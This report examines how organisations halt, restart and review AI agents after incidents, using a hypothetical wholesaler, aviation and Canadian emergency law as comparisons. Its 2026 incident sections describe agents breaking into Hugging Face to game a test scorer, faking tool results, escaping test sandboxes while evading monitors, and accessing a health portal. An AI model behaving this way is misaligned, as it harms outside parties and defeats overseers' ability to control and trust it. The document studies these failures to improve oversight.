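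Staff can also make later changes to the log detectable by storing in each entry a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone alters the 13:20 entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute every fingerprint, so the wholesaler should send the latest one to an outsider, such as its auditor, every few minutes. The auditor's copy would then expose any change to older entries. The method doesn't show that an entry was true when the agent wrote it.

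Investigators also need the agent's saved memory, its instructions, and the exact versions of the model and program. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, the company reran them with selected changes to their surroundings to try to find out why, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The wholesaler could similarly give a copy of the record-editing helper the same mailbox without the suspicious email. The copy should have no working credentials, and nobody should restart the real agent from it, since the saved memory may contain the intruder's instructions.

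The wholesaler should keep each credential's identifying number, who issued it, and where and when the agents used it. It doesn't need to keep the secret itself, and storing it would give anyone who broke into the archive another way in.

### Cutting the power or saving the evidence

Switching off a server erases its working memory, which may hold the only copy of an intruder's program or the list of open connections. Terminating a rented cloud server may also delete its disk. But if copying the memory first takes ten minutes and the payment helper can still send payments during that time, the expected loss is €2,400, at €240 a minute.

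The wholesaler can usually avoid the choice by blocking the helper at the gateway and disconnecting its server from everything except the machine that makes the copy. Staff can then copy the memory and disk before turning off the power. If they can't confirm that the server is isolated, they should cut the power and accept the loss of evidence. They should also immediately ask the model provider and the gateway's operator to preserve their records, because either may routinely delete them.

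Cleaning up can also destroy evidence. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Stopping the system does not violate this rule, but reinstalling it might.

### Reporting and record-keeping duties

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
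|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build the system to log events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, article 19 | The same providers | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | As above |
| EU AI Act, article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control for at least six months; report risks without undue delay and serious incidents immediately | As above |
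| EU AI Act, article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died, and within 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, as above |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
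| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The EU dates are later than in the original Act because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties on high-risk systems in July 2026. The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. Article 73 uses the same definition of a high-risk system, so it covers little before those dates.

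These deadlines start at different moments. The EU's 15 days start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, but the provider must report sooner if it has established a likely link to its system. California's deadline runs from when the incident is discovered, and New York's from when the developer determines that one occurred. A developer that investigates slowly therefore has longer to report in New York. The EU lets a provider send an incomplete report first, which makes a short deadline easier to meet.

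SB 53 defines "critical safety incidents" narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception of the developer's monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. After an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report, which is a good reason for the proposal to add loss-of-control events.

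None of these duties is likely to cover the wholesaler's purchasing agent. But if the intruder also obtained personal data, EU data protection law would generally give the wholesaler 72 hours to notify the authority. Six months is too short to keep the logs of an emergency stop, because an annual audit or a supplier's claim may come later.

### Three rules for restarting

A restart condition states what someone must show before halted agents may run again. At the wholesaler, reasonable conditions would be that:

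- staff have found how the false account numbers got into the database, or have closed every route they can identify;
- the old credentials no longer work, and the agents have new ones;
- staff have dealt with every affected transaction, so that the helper won't pay anyone twice;
- any part of the stop that failed, such as the forgotten mailbox, now works.

The conditions don't specify who decides whether the wholesaler has met them. The expiry of a government order should end its legal force without automatically restarting the agents. The company then regains the right to decide, and it should still check its own restart conditions. Automatic restart is the simplest rule and prevents a stop from continuing through neglect, but the intruder may still be in the mailbox when the order expires at 18:00.

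Another rule allows agents to restart once the operator has fixed the cause of the shutdown. This makes the restart depend on whether the danger has been removed, and the operator knows the system best. But the operator may have fixed the wrong thing, and it has an incentive to restart the agents too early because it loses money every day they are off.

Having an independent party confirm the fix reduces both problems but delays the restart. Suppose an outside check takes two days, costs €2,000 in fees and manual work, and would catch 80% of the faults that the wholesaler had missed. Restarting with a fault still present would cost €24,000, as before. The check is worthwhile if the chance of a remaining fault is above 2,000 ÷ (0.8 × 24,000), or about 10%. The wholesaler could reasonably skip the check after a simple typing error, but should not skip it after an intrusion of unknown origin.

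Independent checkers are biased toward delay because people will blame them for a bad restart but rarely for a slow one. They should have a deadline and be required to name any unmet condition.

### The Boeing 737 MAX grounding

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the EU's regulator grounded it on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft.

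The FAA reversed its position on 13 March. Its emergency order cited new evidence from the Ethiopian wreckage and refined satellite tracking of the flight, which together suggested similarities to the Lion Air crash and a possible shared cause. The order barred American airlines from flying the aircraft and anyone from flying it in US airspace, and it set no expiry date.

Investigators connected both crashes to MCAS, a program that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. In May 2019, Boeing announced that it had finished updating the software and had made 207 flights with it. The following month, FAA pilots testing in a simulator found that a separate computer fault could also push the nose down. Boeing then had to redesign the software so that the two flight computers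 checked each other.

The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, twenty months after issuing it. Its airworthiness directive required new software that compares two sensors, activates MCAS only once for each event and lets the pilots overpower it. Airlines also had to reroute some wiring, adopt new emergency procedures, test the sensors and fly each aircraft once without passengers. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator. Even after the order was lifted, each aircraft could carry passengers only once its airline had done this work.

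The grounding is strong evidence against the first two rules. A three-month order would have expired before anyone had fixed the second fault, and if regulators had relied on Boeing's own confirmation, the aircraft could have returned to service in May 2019. The FAA was not fully independent either, because it had originally certified the aircraft and delegated much of that work to Boeing. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Brazil helped evaluate the changes, and Europe kept its own ban until January 2021.

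The delay cost Boeing and the airlines billions of dollars. That expense was reasonable after 346 deaths, but few businesses would keep a purchasing agent off for twenty months. The case supports independent testing where a mistaken restart could kill people, but it is little help in deciding how long to halt an agent that can only lose money.

### How the laboratories resumed work in 2026

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for any work that could run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first restored a more limited way to run code, then judged each piece of work separately. It prioritized moving safety and alignment research to more secure systems.

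OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

On 20 September a model in training used a misconfiguration to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused again. It had teams of its own agents look for weaknesses. According to the OpenAI statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape the virtual machines meant to contain them, but no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. OpenAI strengthened its defences and resumed on 1 October.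 The public learned of this on 23 October.

Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run. OpenAI now includes attacks by its own agents in the evidence it uses to decide whether training proceeds. This is much better than waiting for a set date, and the attacks did find real flaws, but OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both are part of OpenAI's own organisation. In a separate matter, The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the flaws they found in their earlier review.

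Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and halted higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Before resuming its own tests, it installed a program that blocks attempts to escape the test environment before they run and alerts a person. Outside testers had to accept new rules on isolation and monitoring. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk tasks still awaited manual review or a better version of the blocking program.

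Anthropic restarted before it had finished investigating why its models had misbehaved. That is defensible if the new barriers would stop the behaviour whatever its cause. But the company admits that, in earlier checks of its training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed tasks in use. Outside confirmation before the restart would therefore have been valuable, but Anthropic's planned METR review would come only after it.

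The UK's AI Security Institute was clearer about its conditions. In August it reported that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and said that before resuming them it would tighten internet controls, add live monitoring and reassess how it designs tests. It had made these changes by the time it resumed most testing, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute still judged for itself whether it had met its conditions, but outsiders could at least compare what it did with what it had said it would do.

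Anthropic has since delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January, although no particular incident prompted this. It also says it will wait 14 days after training a model before using it to develop the next one, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026). InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to require independent audits and pauses of 60 to 90 days between model generations. A fixed wait gives people time to run tests, but by itself it has the same weakness as restarting when an order expires.

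### Restarting in stages

In a staged restart, agents begin with fewer permissions than they had before and regain the rest as evidence accumulates. The wholesaler might use these stages:

| Stage | What the payment helper may do | What must happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft payments but send none | Staff check 299 drafts in a row and find no errors |
| 2 | Send five payments a day, only to accounts that staff have confirmed by phone | Two weeks pass without an unexplained payment |
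| 3 | Send payments after an overnight delay, with a person approving any to a changed account | A drill shows that the stop works |
| 4 | Work normally | |

As with the drills, 299 successes in a row make an error rate above 1% unlikely if errors are random. The helper would produce that many drafts in five hours at its usual pace. But an intruder doesn't act at random and may wait until the restrictions end. Stage 2 therefore limits the possible loss to five payments, or €20,000 a day, however good the drafts looked.

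The gateway should enforce these limits, and an unexplained payment at any stage should send the helper back to stage 1 automatically.

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also returned in stages. Perez calls this a structured reopening and says current laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect it. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

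OpenAI's October restart also came with reduced permissions. Its most advanced models train on saved web pages, without access to the live internet, until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI has not said what those improvements would be. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that Anthropic also cut off the live internet for its internal agent tests until it is confident that it can control and track the agents. Both restrictions are sensible, but neither company has published a test for lifting them. Without one agreed in advance, a company under commercial pressure can easily persuade itself that its safeguards are good enough.

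## How the decision is reviewed afterwards

By the time the wholesaler's payment helper is back at work, everyone knows about the intruder, the 12 misdirected payments and the cardboard. The duty officer who halted the agents at 14:00 knew about one unfamiliar account number. A retrospective review examines, after the event, whether a stop was justified, correctly scoped and properly carried out. It has four questions to answer:

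1. Was the stop justified on what was then known? At 14:00 the chance of fraud was about 30%, and anything above 7.7% justified a stop, so yes. The answer would be the same if the supplier had simply changed banks.
2. Was its scope right? Halting all payments was reasonable while nobody knew where the problem lay. Once staff had a list of recently changed accounts, it became harder to justify keeping the other suppliers waiting.
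3. Did it take effect? Only partly. The gateway confirmed within a minute, but the mailbox stayed open and the purchasing agent ordered boxes at 14:05.
4. Were those affected treated properly? That depends on whether the 12 honest suppliers heard why their money was late, and how long the packaging firm waited for its €6,000.

An overall verdict of "good stop" would hide the forgotten mailbox, which is the easiest thing to fix.

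Reviewing the decision is separate from finding the technical cause and from assigning blame. Investigators may need weeks to establish that a forged email changed the records, but that finding doesn't affect whether the duty officer was right at 14:00. A misleading screen can lead a conscientious officer to make a poor decision, and a careless officer who halts the agents for a poor reason may happen to do so during a real intrusion.

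### Judging a decision after its result is known

If the clerk's 30% estimate is accurate, seven out of ten stops like this one will prove needless, and a reviewer who judged by results would condemn seven good decisions. Reviewers are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured hindsight bias in legal judgments in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Their participants read about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. One group decided, as if at a hearing before any flood, whether the city should take the precaution. Another group considered parallel evidence as if at a trial, after a flood had damaged a riverside property, and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking it. In the first group, 24% wanted the precaution, while 57% of the second group found the city negligent.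 A third group also knew about the flood but went through a procedure meant to reduce the bias, and its judgments did not differ significantly from the second group's.

The case was hypothetical, so the percentages will not carry over to reviews of AI agents. But the third group's result suggests that warning reviewers about hindsight bias is not enough, so it is safer not to tell them the outcome.

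The wholesaler could do this by giving the declaration record, as it stood at 14:04, to a manager from another department, mixed in with records of several other alarms, some of them false. The manager would answer the first two questions in writing before learning how any of the alarms turned out, and the last two afterwards, because they depend on the outcome. Anyone who knows the outcome may pick out too many warning signs when assembling the file, so a program should export everything that was on the duty officer's screen.

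Publishing the criteria in advance also helps, because reviewers could otherwise choose a standard that suits the result. If the wholesaler's published policy is to halt payments when the chance of fraud exceeds 7.7%, a reviewer can disagree with the clerk's 30% estimate but can't quietly apply a 50% threshold instead.

"What was then known" depends on whose knowledge is meant. If the IT staff had seen a strange login that morning and told nobody, reviewers should disregard it when judging the duty officer's decision but consider it when judging the company's performance. They should also treat anything the officer could have learned from a quick phone call as known to the officer. When an incident has been widely reported, reviewers can't be kept from knowing the outcome, so only the record and the criteria can guard against hindsight.

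### Choosing a reviewer

| Reviewer | Access | Expertise | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Immediate and nearly complete | Know the system best | Are judging colleagues and their own employer |
| Independent specialists | Whatever the company grants, unless a law or contract gives them more | Good at investigating, but must learn the system | May need the company's goodwill for future access |
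| Regulator or parliamentary committee | Can often compel evidence | May have to hire experts | May be under political pressure, or have had a part in the emergency |

A manager from another department is enough to review a stop that cost €2,000, perhaps with an outside auditor checking a few such reviews each year. When a company's agents have harmed outsiders, someone outside the company should also review the decision, because the company has too much to lose from an honest review and the people harmed have no reason to believe its findings.

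### The Hugging Face incident

A review can cover a lot and still leave out the decisions to stop or continue, as the July 2026 attack shows. Most of the dates here come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | After a security alert, OpenAI's on-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline, revokes the agents' credentials and rebuilds the service |
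| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
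| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more copy from the same family of models |

Hugging Face had the easier decision, since an intruder was inside its production systems. It closed the route the agents had used, revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines without knowing which model was behind the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's account of also saving evidence during the intrusion by retrieving some of the agents' logs from an outside server.

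Hugging Face's investigators then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the investigators switched to an openly available model on their own machines. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

OpenAI's decisions are harder to judge. By 27 June the on-call staff had traced the suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using an internal software service as an improvised message board. They advised that the run did not have to stop. Halting a test wastes some computing time and causes some delay, so the threshold for stopping should have been low, and the advice looks like a mistake even given what the staff knew then. But OpenAI gives no reasons for the advice, and anyone judging it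 today knows the outcome, which is the difficulty that Kamin and Rachlinski found.

The stop on 5 July was too narrow because it covered only the compromised service and the credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, before OpenAI understood why the agents were behaving this way, and agents were back on the internet minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July. The leaders handling the incident didn't grasp the importance of the message board, although the on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. Given the information they had, the leaders' choice is easier to excuse than the company's failure to pass the information on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

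OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that its agents had obtained, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. By then, Hugging Face had spent a week investigating an intruder it could not identify. Once OpenAI made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day, which is hard to fault.

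The shutdown took much longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but they later found another copy with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. A reviewer who relied on the first report would have concluded that the shutdown took full effect after four days instead of ten.

### What the two reports could establish

OpenAI published its report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published a separate one. The reports are 37 and 91 pages long, respectively, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

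OpenAI examined how the attack unfolded, why its safeguards failed and what it should change. It found that its agents had been trying to cheat on the test, and that tasks no model had ever solved made this worse. Such tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests.

The technical report says that some missed early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's summary from the same day says "should have". The difference matters because only the second is an admission that somebody ought to have acted. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responded.

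In METR and Redwood's investigation, reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Their seven questions included which models were involved, how the agents collaborated and whether the agents tried to conceal what they did. The researchers concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents were trying to get around a check on their methods, but OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

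The METR report is a good investigation of why the agents misbehaved, but it doesn't review the people who could have stopped them. Its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, and events after 13 July, including the shutdown. As a result, no independent reviewer has published an answer to any of the four review questions about OpenAI's decisions.

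Even within its scope, the team could not establish everything:

- The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, by METR's estimate.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked. Those the team found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.
- The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The team saw no sign that its helpers had lied but was not confident it would have noticed.
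- The researchers could not question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away.

The terms limited the team's independence too. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

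That admission makes the report more trustworthy, but it also shows the problem with investigators depending on a company's invitation. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US transport accidents. If companies won't grant this voluntarily, the commenter would consider requiring it by law after sufficiently severe incidents. OpenAI did invite the team back twice and supplied far more data than at first, when the researchers had only about 285 selected transcripts.

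According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

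Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked its claim that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. OpenAI improved those monitors after the attack, so the claim benefits from hindsight. A fairer test would run the monitors as they were before the incident and also count their false alarms on ordinary tests. An earlier alarm would also have helped only if staff had then stopped the test. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert, correctly traced it to the test and let the test continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule is supposed to prevent that, but those staff might have decided within half an hour that nothing was wrong.

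### The Medicare portal case

In Australia, the avoidable delay may have come after the discovery. In the Medicare portal case, agents accessed an online portal of the country's public health insurance scheme in June 2026. The access was discovered in August, but the government was not notified until 10 September, between ten days and nearly six weeks later. OpenAI, by contrast, told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

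This interval belongs under the fourth review question, since a government that doesn't know about the access can't check the portal or warn the people who use it. An investigation limited to the agents' behaviour would not cover it. A parliamentary hearing followed in October. Members of parliament usually understand models less well than METR does, and some will care more about publicity than about the answers. But they can ask in public why the notice took so long, and the organisation they are questioning doesn't choose which dates the hearing covers.

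### Blame-free review and accountability

In a blame-free review, nothing people say about their honest mistakes can be used to discipline them. The best argument for this is that people who expect punishment leave things out. Suppose the wholesaler's clerk first noticed the strange account at 13:40 but went to lunch, and another 20 payments went out before 14:00. The wholesaler will learn about the delay only if the clerk can safely admit it. Otherwise the review will conclude that the clerk acted at once, and nobody will think of giving clerks a stop button they can press as they leave.

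The best argument against promising no blame concerns the people who were harmed. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's learning process. Someone who loses money because a company ignored a warning deserves to know who was responsible, and a company that faces no penalty for stopping late has little reason to stop early. The promise is meant to protect the tired engineer on call, but it can also protect executives who left a dangerous test unmonitored.

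Much of this conflict disappears if the protection covers employees' statements but doesn't limit the company's liability. Similarly, an American statute keeps the NTSB's reports on transport accidents out of lawsuits for damages, but injured people can still sue using other evidence. The wholesaler could keep review interviews out of personnel files while letting suppliers' lawyers see the payment logs. The protection should end if someone deliberately sabotaged the agents or falsified the record.

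Publicly naming the OpenAI staff who gave the advice on 27 June would achieve very little. It would teach the next person on call to halt everything or to put nothing in writing. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. This suggests that the staff lacked clear enough rules at the time, and it is fair to hold the company responsible for that.

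METR's worry about discouraging invitations is the argument for blame-free review applied to companies. The argument is weaker for companies than for individuals, because a law can force a company to open its files to investigators but can't make a clerk volunteer what happened at 13:40.

### Measuring stops and failures to stop

If OpenAI reviewed only its stops, it would never review what happened on 27 June, because nothing stopped that day. Reviewing only stops would also miss most AI incidents, since Perez found no stop in about 80% of the incidents he studied.

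Leaving these cases out also biases the review's conclusions. Suppose the wholesaler's monitors raise 100 alarms in a year. Staff stop the agents for ten of them, of which four are real frauds and six are false alarms. They clear the other 90, but five of those are real frauds. At the usual costs, the six needless stops cost €12,000 and the five missed frauds cost €120,000. Reviewers who examine only the ten stops will count only the €12,000 and will probably conclude, wrongly, that staff should stop the agents less often.

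The wholesaler therefore needs measures of both kinds of error:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to declare | From when anyone in the organisation has enough evidence until someone orders the stop | OpenAI: 5 hours 34 minutes from the alert on 19 July, or 22 days from the one on 27 June |
| Time to full effect | From the order until nothing within the scope can act | OpenAI: about ten days |
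| Needless stops | Share of stops for which the danger was not real | Wholesaler: 6 of 10 |
| Missed stops | Share of real dangers for which nobody ordered a stop in time | Wholesaler: 5 of 9 |

The time to declare depends heavily on when measurement starts, as OpenAI's two figures show. The definition counts evidence held anywhere in the organisation, which prevents a company from starting at the last alert, as it will be tempted to do. Reviewers still have to decide when the evidence became sufficient, and they should do so without knowing the outcome if they can.

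A stop can turn out to be needless and still have been justified, so the number of needless stops should never be a target for individual staff. The number can also be too low. With a 7.7% threshold, the weakest alarm worth acting on is real only about once in 13 times. If four stops in ten turn out to be real, as at the wholesaler, staff may be waiting for too much evidence. The five missed frauds also suggest this.

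Missed stops are the hardest to count because nobody records them. The wholesaler can start with complaints from unpaid suppliers and fraud reports from its bank, then check whether anyone had a warning. It can also recheck a random sample of the alarms that staff cleared. Rechecking 30 of the 90 would give it an 88% chance of finding at least one of the five frauds.

A company with one or two emergencies a year can't learn much from percentages, but it can time its drills. It can also use the stand-down drills that Homeland Security News Wire recommends to measure the time to full effect. To measure the time to declare, it needs a drill that not everybody knows is coming. For example, the wholesaler could put an unfamiliar account number into a test copy of its supplier database one afternoon, without telling the clerk, and time how long the payments continue.

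## How stopping agents fits within wider emergency powers

The wholesaler can halt its own agents at any time, but a government needs legal authority to halt agents that belong to someone else. Most countries already have laws for floods, riots and wars that might provide this authority. An emergency-authority regime is the body of law that determines who may use exceptional powers, for how long and under whose control. A complete regime has seven parts: a declaration that starts the emergency, a limited set of powers, an expiry date, control by the legislature, review by the courts, compensation for people harmed by the measures, and an inquiry afterwards.

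### Canada's Emergencies Act

Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) replaced the War Measures Act, which had almost no preconditions and which the government used in 1970 to call up the military in Quebec. The newer act covers public welfare emergencies (such as floods, epidemics and accidents), public order emergencies, international emergencies and war.

A national emergency of any kind must be urgent, critical and temporary, and must be one that no other Canadian law is enough to deal with. It must also either endanger Canadians' lives, health or safety on a scale that a province cannot handle, or seriously threaten the country's security or sovereignty. For a public order emergency, the seven parts work as follows.

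| Part | What happens in a public order emergency |
|---|---|
| Declaration | The cabinet must have reasonable grounds to believe that the emergency exists and requires special measures |
| Limited powers | The cabinet may use only listed powers, such as banning some assemblies or the use of specified property |
| Expiry | The declaration ends after 30 days unless the cabinet renews it, for up to 30 days at a time |
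| Legislative control | Both houses receive a motion to confirm the declaration within seven sitting days, and either can end it |
| Court review | Judges can decide whether the cabinet's grounds were reasonable |
| Compensation | A minister must award reasonable compensation for losses the measures cause, subject to any maximum in the regulations |
| Inquiry | An inquiry must start within 60 days of the end of the emergency and report to Parliament within 360 |

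The original draft required only that the cabinet be "of the opinion" that there was an emergency. Parliament changed this to require "reasonable grounds" so that people could challenge a declaration in court, according to Law360 Canada's *Scope of cabinet statutory discretion*.

The compensation rule is generous because a company that lost business under an emergency order would not have to prove that the government had taken its property, as it might have to in the United States. Nobody can sue an official personally for acting in good faith, but the state remains liable. Anyone who accepts compensation must give up the right to sue the state over the same measures.

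### The 2022 declaration

The government first used the act in February 2022. Hundreds of vehicles had blocked central Ottawa since late January in a protest against Covid-19 rules, and other protesters had blocked several border crossings. On 14 February the cabinet declared a public order emergency. It banned some assemblies and required banks to freeze, without a court order, the accounts of people involved. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration by 185 votes to 151. The government revoked it on 23 February, after police had cleared Ottawa and before the Senate had voted.

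The Public Order Emergency Commission (2023), the inquiry that Canada's Emergencies Act required, heard 76 witnesses and examined more than 85,000 documents. Its head, the judge Paul Rouleau, found that the cabinet had met the "very high threshold" for using the act. CTV News' *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies Act, commission finds* reports that he reached this conclusion "with reluctance".

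The courts have so far disagreed. A Federal Court judge ruled in January 2024 that the declaration was unreasonable, and the appeal court unanimously upheld that ruling in the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). It had three main reasons:

- Existing law had not failed. Police removed protesters from the Ambassador Bridge, the country's busiest border crossing, the day before the declaration, after a court had ordered an end to the blockade.
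- The government relied heavily on economic damage, but a public order emergency of this kind requires a threat or act of serious violence. The only substantial evidence of that was a cache of weapons at one border crossing, which police had already seized.
- Canada's intelligence service had advised that the protests did not threaten national security. The cabinet could disagree, but it acted without waiting for the second assessment that its most senior official had requested that day.

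The Federal Court of Appeal also found that the measures violated protesters' freedom of expression and the right against unreasonable searches. Its summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), describes the order to the banks as "ad hoc and fraught with confusion".

The government asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to hear a further appeal. The court agreed on 22 October and will also hear cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups, according to Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa’s Emergencies Act appeal*. The earlier rulings stand until the court decides.

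Both the commission and the court tried to judge the cabinet on what it knew at the time. The court held that the cabinet needed enough evidence to believe there was a threat, whether or not the threat was real. The commission and the court applied this test to much the same evidence but disagreed about whether the cabinet had met it.

The court seems to have the better argument on whether other laws were enough, because the police were reopening the borders without the act. The government's best reply is that Ottawa was still blocked after more than two weeks, and its police chief had said there might be no "policing solution". Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), whose author assisted lawyers for one of the challengers, attributes this to municipal incompetence and a reluctant province. A failure to use ordinary powers is a weak reason for granting extraordinary ones,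 though that argument did not help the residents.

The appeal court ruled almost four years after an emergency that lasted nine days. Its ruling may restrain future cabinets, but it came too late to unfreeze anyone's bank account. In a short emergency, most of the protection has to come from the expiry date and the legislature.

### The United States and Britain

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 is much looser. It doesn't define an emergency. The president declares one and names the other statutes whose powers he intends to use. The emergency lasts a year, but the president can renew it indefinitely, and presidents have kept the emergency over Iran going since 1979. Congress can end an emergency by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 Donald Trump vetoed a resolution to end the emergency he had declared to pay for a border wall, and Congress failed to override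 him. The act requires neither compensation nor an inquiry.

Some of the US president's emergency powers would stop AI agents only by stopping almost everything else. For example, the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming that there is a war or a threat of war.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 sets stricter time limits. Ministers can make emergency regulations only if the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can then make new ones. An emergency can include serious disruption to the supply of money, communications or health services, so a large failure of AI agents might qualify.

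Ministers did not use these regulations even during the Covid-19 pandemic. They relied on public health law and a new act of Parliament, which gave them more time between votes. Strict controls on one power achieve little if the government can use a different power with weaker controls.

### Powers limited to one industry

A regulator for a single industry can often stop something dangerous without anyone declaring a national emergency. Three American regulators have very different versions of this power.

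| Regulator | When it may seek or order a stop | Whether it needs a court | How long the order lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Death or serious injury could occur before normal enforcement removes the danger | Yes, a judge must give the order | As the court decides, but at most five days if the employer had no notice |
| Environmental Protection Agency, under the Clean Air Act | Pollution presents an imminent and substantial danger, and a lawsuit would be too slow | Not at first | Up to 60 days, or longer if the agency sues within that time |
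| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | An emergency affects air safety | No, though a court can review the order later | No fixed limit |

Requiring an inspector to ask a judge protects a factory from overcaution, but the process would be too slow for most agents. The aviation power, which the FAA used to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, is fast enough, but its orders have no expiry date, so the regulator has little reason to resolve the matter quickly.

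The environmental power is probably the best model for agents. The agency can act immediately but must take its evidence to a judge within 60 days if it wants the stop to last. Sixty days is a long time for a business to go without its purchasing system, so a law on agents might reasonably allow ten days.

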